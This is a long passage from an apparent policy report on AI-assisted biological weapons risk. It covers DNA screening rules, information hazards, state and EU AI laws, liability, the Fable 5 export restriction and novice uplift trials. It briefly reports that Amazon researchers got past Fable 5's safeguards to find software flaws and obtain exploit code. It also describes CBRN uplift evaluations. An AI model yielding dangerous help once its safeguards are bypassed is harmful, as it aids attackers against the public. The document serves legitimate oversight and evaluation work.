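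The strategy would also hinder science. Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, reports that RAND wants to protect some of the biological tools and datasets behind current medical advances. Much biological data is free to everyone because scientists produced it to make discoveries and save lives. Guerra proposes tiered access so that legitimate scientists could still use the datasets most open to misuse. That seems reasonable if the restricted set stays small, but scientists at poorer institutions might find it harder to prove they qualify.

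Many of the measures are beyond an AI company's control. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends better disease surveillance and stronger enforcement of existing protections for materials and equipment, alongside safeguards on AI tools. A developer can pay for some of this work and argue for the rest, but only governments can enforce the law.

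### The American rules on ordering synthetic DNA

Governments have recently done the most at the materials layer. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes screening as a security check on orders for custom DNA. The supplier compares the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or rejects the order.

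Progress has been slow. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening back to 2002, when scientists showed they could make poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and describes what followed as "a progression of reactive steps" by government and private companies. Many suppliers now screen voluntarily, but Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, calls this "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win business.

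In 2024 the US government made the use of screened suppliers a condition of federal life-science funding. On 5 May 2025 a presidential order told agencies to revise or replace those rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main duties:

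- Scientists with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must check orders with screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They also have to check who their customers are, tell the authorities about suspicious requests and retain their records for eight years or more.
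- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that verified screening has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The earlier rules relied largely on suppliers to vouch for their own screening, but NIST will now send test orders to check that it works. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

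The rules take full effect only in October 2027, and they do not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. Suppliers may choose to screen everyone, but the rules do not require it. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy but says some of its key terms are vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it does not cover some equipment and some ways of working with DNA. NIST has a lot to do in a short time without assured funding. A future president could revise the policy, because it is not a law.

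Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to more of the market. In June 2026 Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined scientists, security experts and former officials in signing an open letter for mandatory screening and record-keeping (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). Supporting such rules before release is useful, but it is also easy for AI developers, because the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA suppliers, as ChinaTalk notes. If AI companies want to cite screening as a reason to release stronger models, it would be fair for them to help pay for it.

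No American law can cover every supplier. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, which recommends putting the subject on the agenda of US–China talks. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) is more hopeful about the effect of American rules abroad. It suggests that foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt the American standard even without a treaty. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have also begun their own efforts.

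### When a warning spreads the idea

An information hazard, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in 2011, is a danger that comes from the spread of true information. A warning about AI and biological weapons can be one, because an attacker may learn from it which methods are promising or which defences are weak. Even a general warning can do harm. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easily people could make them. The memo was on an al-Qaeda computer that the journalist Alan Cullison obtained in Kabul.

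Newspapers and company reports discuss the general idea constantly, so it is too late to keep it secret, but developers can still limit who sees the details. A developer can tell the public in a system card that its model has become better at a broad kind of task, and give the specific findings only to the people who can repair the weakness. The makers of screening software, for example, need to know exactly what their product missed.

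DNA screening shows why some secrecy helps. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72% of all suppliers, would catch a dangerous order. An attacker who picked a supplier at random would usually fail, but one who knew which suppliers were weak might succeed. The goals therefore also include "strategic ambiguity", or disclosing too little for an attacker to identify those suppliers.

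Secrecy is also dangerous, because a company can use it to hide bad results. If only the developer and a few officials see the evidence, the public cannot tell whether it is being withheld for safety or to protect the company. A fair compromise is to let outside reviewers with no stake in the release see all the evidence, and to publish their conclusions without the technical details. The company should also say that it has withheld something, as Anthropic must when it removes passages from its risk reports.

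### Defences that take years

A more serious difficulty is that biological defences often take much longer to prepare than software repairs. The defenders who used Mythos Preview had about two months before Fable reached the public, which was enough time to repair a lot of software.

| Defence | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, treatments and tests under the 100 Days Mission, an international effort | 100 days after someone identifies the threat, as a goal |
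| The new US rules on DNA orders | 29 months from the presidential order to full effect |
| A new British biosecurity centre in Surrey | About eight years from announcement to operation |

The 100-day figure comes from HSToday's *UK to Launch Biothreats Radar While Addressing the Risks of Biotechnology*. It is an ambition, and even if scientists achieved it, a contagious disease could spread widely in that time. The British centre will cost £1 billion and should open in the financial year 2033–34, according to Ngày Nay's *Chính phủ Anh đầu tư 1 tỷ bảng xây dựng trung tâm*.

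These times make the strict version of the duty very hard to follow. Open models trail the best closed ones by roughly two to seven months in general ability and cybersecurity. If biology is similar and a company waited eight years for a laboratory, others would release equivalent models long before it did. The wait would delay medical research and provide very little protection. But a company could satisfy the modest version by donating some credits and publishing a warning, then launch the next day.

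A developer can avoid both problems by tying each kind of access to a specific defence. For example, it might promise to reserve its fullest answers on DNA design for vetted users until the American screening rules take full effect in October 2027, and then to review whether the rules work. Outsiders could check whether it had kept that promise. The protection would still depend on how well the defence works, and these rules leave out customers without federal funding.

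Preparation can also start long before anyone knows what a particular model will do, because disease surveillance, vaccine factories and hospital plans help against natural outbreaks as well as deliberate ones. Gronvall makes this point about the DNA rules, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness whatever the cause of the next pandemic. Investing in these general defences is also the best answer to Collingridge's dilemma, since it requires no accurate forecast of AI and does some good even if the danger from AI turns out to be small.

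Defenders have other advantages. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, which summarises a RAND analysis, concludes that biology currently favours the attacker, because a single pathogen that gets past defences could cause a global catastrophe, but that governments, universities and drug companies have far more money and equipment than attackers, who must work in secret. Early access to AI could help defenders keep that lead, provided they also have the staff and laboratories to use it.

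### Who speaks for the public

Most of this preparation involves experts. Anthropic chose the companies and agencies that received Mythos Preview. The 25 people at the Paris workshop came from government, industry and research institutions. The British lab's advisory committee will draw on academia, industry and the third sector, meaning charities and similar groups. Such groups may represent some of the people at risk, but the lab has announced no separate role for ordinary citizens. This falls short of what Guston meant by engagement and what Stilgoe and colleagues meant by inclusion.

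Members of the public can answer many of the questions a release raises, even if, as a company might point out, they cannot judge a virology test. They can say how much risk they would accept for faster medical progress, who should count as a trusted user, and whether a country that gains little from a model should share its dangers. Experts have no special authority on these questions, and those who work for AI companies have an interest in the answers.

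Three weeks between first testing and release is also too short for consultation, so developers and governments would have to consult people in advance about general rules instead of individual models. Guston's research centre helped organise a similar consultation in 2008, in which groups of citizens at six places in the United States discussed using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. A panel on AI and biology could consider invented cases with no sensitive details, which would limit the information hazard. A company would then have to explain any release that went against the panel's advice.

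David Relman, the Stanford microbiologist who had objected to the way influenza researchers decided their own moratorium, told The Irish Times that scientists do not yet agree on how much risk AI poses in biology. But he thinks scientists and policymakers are unprepared, and that "one screw-up" could destroy the public's remaining trust in science and medicine for years. That would hurt vaccine researchers and doctors who had no part in the release, and health agencies would find it much harder to contain an outbreak if people no longer trusted them.

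## The view that public authorities should decide

People who hold this view think that when a release could contribute to mass deaths, a public authority should set the acceptable level of risk, check the company's evidence and have the power to block the release. Otherwise, a company could match its safeguards to its model's abilities, build a safety case and help hospitals prepare, and still be the only judge of whether it had done enough.

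That power could take different forms. A licensing agency would have to approve each model before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. An agency with narrower powers would let the company decide whether to release a model, but could order changes or a withdrawal afterwards. A law could also give officials no say over releases and only require companies to publish their test results and report them truthfully. Most current American law does no more than this.

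### Why a company should not decide alone

Governments already make comparable decisions about danger on everyone's behalf, such as where a power company may build a nuclear reactor. Voters can remove a government that decides badly, but not the board of an AI company. Hansson also thinks that exposing people to danger is justified only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking, and a public process comes closer to that than a company's own procedure. However, a government's mandate ends at its border, and a pandemic that began with help from an American model could kill people in other countries who have no vote in American elections.

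Governments also know things that companies do not. The danger from a model depends partly on who is trying to make a weapon and what they still lack. Intelligence agencies study this using sources they often cannot share. The gap in knowledge is especially wide for nuclear weapons, because so much of the relevant information is classified.

Companies also earn money from releasing models. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, notes that Anthropic has advertised for a specialist in chemical weapons and explosives and that OpenAI reportedly posted a similar job. He thinks people in these jobs do much the same work as treaty inspectors but answer to company executives, and that commercial considerations can override their advice.

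Officials are not neutral either. Their government may want the same models for its armed forces and may be anxious to stay ahead of rival countries. The more defensible claim is that officials face checks from courts, legislatures and elections that a company's leaders do not face in the same way.

### How weapons treaties reach companies

Some people treat the release of a dangerous model as an arms control problem. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbid their member states to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons, and require each state to prevent people under its jurisdiction from doing so. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every country to enforce laws against private groups that try to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials and technology.

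These agreements bind states, so they apply to companies only through national law. American law, for example, makes it a crime to knowingly develop a biological weapon or help a foreign state or an organisation do so. A developer that releases a general-purpose model doesn't normally know that a particular customer wants a weapon, so the offence would rarely apply. None of the three agreements mentions AI. One could argue that a government fails in its duty of prevention if it lets companies sell help with making weapons, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate to hold governments to that duty.

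The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how an international body can oversee private firms through national laws. States require chemical companies to declare certain substances and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states. Sofi notes that the OPCW wants AI companies to work with it, but the OPCW cannot make them disclose test results or consult it before a release. He proposes requiring developers to submit their CBRN evaluations to an outside body with the expertise to assess them.

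A detailed evaluation of what a model can do would be useful to an attacker, and an international body would have trouble keeping it secret from 193 governments. It therefore seems better for developers to send the details to national authorities and for international bodies to work on common standards.

### What the law requires before a release

The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes California's SB 53 as the first American law on frontier AI safety. SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

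SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this in one of three ways:

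- by giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition addresses added risk by excluding information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore argue that a textbook contains the same information, but not that a rival's model provides it.

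A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part that outsiders played. No authority approves these documents or has the legal power to stop the release. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. For the smallest company covered by these rules, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

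Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California would have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and its Attorney General's suspicions to enforce SB 53. The law does turn a company's voluntary promises into legal duties, but this gives companies a reason to promise less, because a strict framework creates heavier duties than a vague one.

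New York at first went further. The original RAISE Act prohibited a release that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. Legislators later replaced that text and appear to have dropped the ban, since the headings of the new version, in the bill published by the New York State Senate, cover matters such as transparency, reporting and violations but not a ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York and California now require identical frameworks and release reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way.

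Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, also requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the rules on safety frameworks, which is a narrower question than whether a model is safe to release. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard, because developers operate in these states and across the country.

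The European Union gives officials more power. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must assess and reduce that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act's Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, lists CBRN weapons among the risks to assess. A signatory promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and to report on the model to the AI Office around the time of release.

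The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval. But under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers began on 2 August 2026. They would have little effect on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

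| Law | Takes effect | Main duty around a release | Can an authority stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework and a summary of risk assessments | No, it can only seek penalties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | January 2027 | The same as in California | Apparently not |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Similar, with a yearly independent audit | Apparently not |
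| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risk | It doesn't approve releases in advance, but it can order a restriction or withdrawal |

### Government testers without a veto

Some governments test models themselves. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models before release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that CAISI focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute does similar work. Neither institution has the legal power to demand a model or delay its release, so both depend on developers to cooperate.

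The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, kept the American system voluntary. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, but it considers only their cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

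Many governments would struggle to use stronger powers well. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares public information on 24 countries, up to the end of August. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at verifying what companies do. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling how models are deployed or for reporting incidents. An agency without good testers of its own would have to rely on evidence from the company it was judging.

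### When victims sue

Courts can also impose duties on developers, though usually only after someone has suffered harm. In a negligence case, the victim must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the harm. Causation is harder to prove when an attacker misused the model, because courts often find that a deliberate crime by someone else breaks the causal link to the company.

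The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, holds that a third party's crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because it risked that crime. For example, a locksmith who leaves a customer's labelled keys on the pavement cannot escape responsibility for a burglary just by blaming the burglar.

American courts have reached different results in terrorism cases. In 1999 a federal appeals court refused to hold fertiliser makers liable for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, in which the attackers had turned a common fertiliser ingredient into an explosive. In 2003 a federal judge allowed victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks to pursue claims against airlines and airport security companies, because a crash was a foreseeable hazard of careless passenger screening.

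Like the fertiliser makers, an AI developer supplies a general product with many honest uses. But if it hosts the model, it also controls who gets access, much as the airlines did. A victim could use the developer's published threshold as evidence that it foresaw the attack, but would still have to prove that the model's help made a difference. That could be very hard if the attacker had used several sources.

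Some American courts decide whether a company was careless by comparing the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Skipping the precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

Suppose a three-month delay would cost a company $200 million and reduce the chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by 1 in 10,000. The delay would reduce expected harm (P × L) by $1 billion, so the company should wait. But no company can pay more than it owns. If this one is worth $1 trillion, roughly the value that Fortune (2026) gives for Anthropic, the delay reduces the damages it can expect to pay by only $100 million, so it would make more money by releasing the model now. Liability therefore deters carelessness least when the possible disaster is much larger than the company, so it cannot replace checks before release.

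### What the developers propose

Anthropic (2026) has asked for rules stricter than the three American state laws in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal written mainly for the US government. The rules would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to:

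- test their models for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could make the other three worse;
- publish a safety framework, a system card with each materially more capable model they release for general access, and a risk report at least every six months;
- certify to a government agency each year that they follow their framework;
- give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models and unredacted reports, and let it publish its disagreements;
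- protect their models from theft and report serious incidents within 15 days;
- protect employees who raise concerns.

Fines would rise with a company's global revenue. A company that followed the federal rules could still be sued under state law. Congress would override state safety laws only if it passed a law at least as strong. The list of dangers is narrower than California's because it leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

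Anthropic also thinks there should ultimately be a way to block or deter dangerous releases, but it offers options instead of a single recommendation. In one version, an agency could act if:

- a company had not published the required reports;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the company or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

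The agency could then seek fines, bar the company from releasing more models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, the law might require the agency to go through the courts, treat equally capable models alike and act only on the listed grounds.

This falls well short of a licence, because a company could release a model without permission and the agency would mostly respond afterwards, which is too late for open weights. Limiting the agency to the listed grounds would also give up one of the main reasons for involving the state, because the agency could not act solely on intelligence that a terrorist group was getting useful help from a model. A narrow emergency power that lapsed unless a court quickly upheld it would deal with this case. Anthropic suggests something similar for imminent risks, but only to speed up action on the listed grounds.

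Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had also called for mandatory national safety rules. So far the federal government has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, so it gives no official the power to stop a release.

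### Slow, captured or outcompeted

Critics doubt that officials would decide better than companies. Governments can be slow, as the 15-month delay to the American rules on DNA orders shows. If an agency took that long to review each model, scientists would always work with outdated tools, while attackers could use open models from countries without such an agency.

Companies may also gain too much influence over the people who regulate them. BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft of Trump's executive order gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before its release to other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. Mitchell (2026) says Trump postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, his former AI adviser.

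In that case the industry wanted weaker rules. Large companies can also benefit from strict rules if smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them. The revenue thresholds in the state laws and in Anthropic's proposal reduce this problem, but under them a small company with a dangerous model would have few or no duties.

Strict rules could also make a country's developers less competitive. If American companies had to wait for a licence, customers might move to Chinese models, and the United States would lose business without becoming much safer. This is a serious objection to rules that bind only domestic companies, but a weaker one to the EU's rules, which apply to any company that offers a model in the European market, wherever it is based.

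### The restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government blocked access to a frontier model in June 2026, which is a useful test of these objections. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public model that followed early access under Project Glasswing. At the same time, it released Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

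On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government was worried about cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tested older and weaker models, many found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. These are the company's own tests, and it wanted the order lifted, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also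 describes the abilities in the Amazon report as "not cutting-edge".

On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports the conditions, citing a letter that Reuters had seen. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to restore the controls. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

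Officials acted just three days after the release, but they had already had a chance to raise concerns. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch. That voluntary arrangement did not specify what would count as a failure or who could delay the release if one occurred.

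The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer. According to Anthropic, the order gave no specific details of the security concern. It came ten days after an executive order that had kept government review voluntary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the legal basis novel. The Commerce Department had told industry in three earlier opinions that using software remotely does not count as an export. It also seemed to assume it already had a power over remote access that a bill before Congress would give it. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official quoted by CyberScoop, said the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

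The order also affected people far outside the government's mandate. Some European politicians called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it showed that Europe needed its own AI.

Anthropic complied but objected that the same standard, if officials applied it to everyone, would also stop its competitors from releasing new models. It still supported a legal power to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The episode is stronger evidence against improvised control than against public control in general. A law could have required the department to give reasons, compare the model with others already on sale and defend its decision in court within days.

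A biological case would be harder for officials to judge. Anthropic could check the Amazon report by running the same requests on other models, but biological risk can't be tested so directly. Officials would have to act on indirect evidence, such as laboratory work with harmless organisms and intelligence about attackers. A law on biological risk would therefore need to set in advance how much of this evidence justifies a temporary suspension, and how soon the suspension ends if no more evidence supports it.

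## How much current models help a would-be attacker

Officials who want to suspend a model over biological risk and companies that want to release one both have to rely on indirect evidence of how much it would help an attacker. If models already help attackers a lot, the case for making developers prove safety first is much stronger, because delaying a release is then more likely to prevent deaths than to cause them. The case for giving a public authority power over releases is also stronger, and DNA suppliers and hospitals need to prepare sooner. If models help very little, people who would count only the risk a model adds have the better argument, and heavy safeguards mostly hinder biologists. Matching safeguards to capability could work in either case, but only if someone can measure how much models help attackers.

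### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence comes from a randomized study reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. An independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use both the internet and the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the classifiers switched off.

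Every participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a low-risk virus as a stand-in. Before the groups were separated, everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models, but staff taught them no laboratory techniques. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

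The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with models, four did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). A gap that small could easily be due to chance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
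| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

Few people finished the core tasks, so the trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect, and its results don't prove that the models were useless. Even if models had doubled the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the trial would have missed the effect almost two times in three.

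The researchers therefore pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that access to models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could have no effect or even slightly reduce a novice's chance of success, but it is unlikely to multiply that chance by more than 2.6. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered comparison.

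People with models also tended to get further before they failed. On 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked, more people succeeded with models than without. As a group, those with models also successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

Participants had an easier job than a real attacker in some ways. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain outside materials, and could attempt the tasks separately instead of as one continuous process. But an attacker might have much longer than eight weeks, more practice with AI, and newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

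### Bad advice or lack of practical skill

Some people thought the trial confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn through practice and cannot easily get from text. Others thought it showed only that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough yet.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study from SecureBio and RAND, re-examines the participants' conversations with the models. It focuses on the DNA task, which begins with choosing materials, a step that requires no practical skill. The original paper counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, so practical skill looked like the main obstacle.

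But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right. According to the laboratory notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people with an approach that could have worked, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded. This is about twice the 21% based on the original count.

If all 60 had started with a workable approach and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those 29 may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, bad advice from the models seems to explain a good part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues say that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a new trial could find more uplift.

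The trial is also a reason to doubt that tacit knowledge is a solid barrier. The researchers had expected novices to struggle to grow cells, because scientists usually learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. More than half of the novices managed it with the internet alone. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which suggests that people can learn some laboratory skills from videos.

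### Questions on a computer

Models helped novices much more when there was no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the company Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests. Some worked with models and others with only the internet, for up to 13 hours on the longest problems. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

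The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Their accuracy was closer to three and a half times that of novices without models.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Not given here | 25.3% | 32.5% |

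The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes the comparison with them less impressive. There were also few novices. Ten people without a science background answered all the written questions, and the other 47 typically did one programming task each. Participants knew whether they had access to a model, which may have affected how hard they tried.

On one of the eight tests, a long virology design problem, models gave no advantage. The researchers had given everyone the published paper the problem was based on, and they suspect this made the task a matter of reading the paper rather than searching for information. If so, much of the uplift on the other tests may have come from finding and combining information, which would be less help to an attacker who already had good sources. The evidence is weak, however, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the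 instructions, and some models refused to answer.

On most tests, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices who used models. The novices evidently did not know how to use the models well or when to trust them. An attacker who copied a model's answers might sometimes do better than one who tried to improve on them, and novices may need less skill as the models improve.

### Attack plans graded by experts

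In another kind of trial, people plan an attack on paper. RAND ran an early one with 15 teams, some of which used models from the summer of 2023, and found no significant difference between their plans and those of the teams without a model.

Anthropic later ran planning trials on its own models, including Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues report that novices' plans to acquire biological weapons improved notably with AI help, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. But they also note that earlier studies of such help were very small, with as few as 8 to 10 participants.

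*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run by Amazon, that covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon. In it, 527 people with limited scientific training planned imaginary attacks. One group used only the internet, another used an unreleased frontier model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

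The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model raised a grade by at least 10% of the scale, and by more than chance could explain, both when people wrote a new plan and when they revised an old one. Only the radiological plans met this test. The biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. In chemistry, the model improved the practical organisation of revised plans but not the science.

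Amazon then gave the model further safety training and updated its content filter. When the company repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the limits.

The result for biology is reassuring, though not conclusive. A model that helped people write a dangerous first plan but did not help them revise one would not have counted as providing material uplift. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are experts' estimates of what would have worked. Amazon also chose the threshold and tested a model it was preparing to release.

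Companies should not assume that biology is always the best indicator of how much a model helps an attacker. The clearest uplift in the trial was radiological, and a company that tested only for biological and chemical risk would have missed it, although a radiological weapon would probably do much less harm than a contagious pathogen.

### Tests of the model alone

Human trials take months, so companies mostly test models without human participants. One such test, the Virology Capabilities Test, measures how well models can give practical help with experiments that have gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that by 2025 the leading model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in the experts' own specialities. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests.

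These scores show that the models contain a great deal of biological knowledge, but not that a novice could use it. Active Site's researchers chose several of the models in their trial because they already scored very well on such tests, yet only 5.2% of the people who used the models completed the core tasks. The tests also become less useful once a model outscores every expert, because nobody knows how much more danger each extra point represents.

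A score also depends on how often the model refuses to answer. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra have the same weights, but that GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 15 percentage points higher on OpenAI's test of knowledge relevant to biological risk when refusals earned no credit. When refusals counted as correct answers, GPT-Rosalind-6 exceeded the warning score for the High level on three of four tests. OpenAI cautions that the tests cover specific abilities, not a model's full capacity to cause biological harm.

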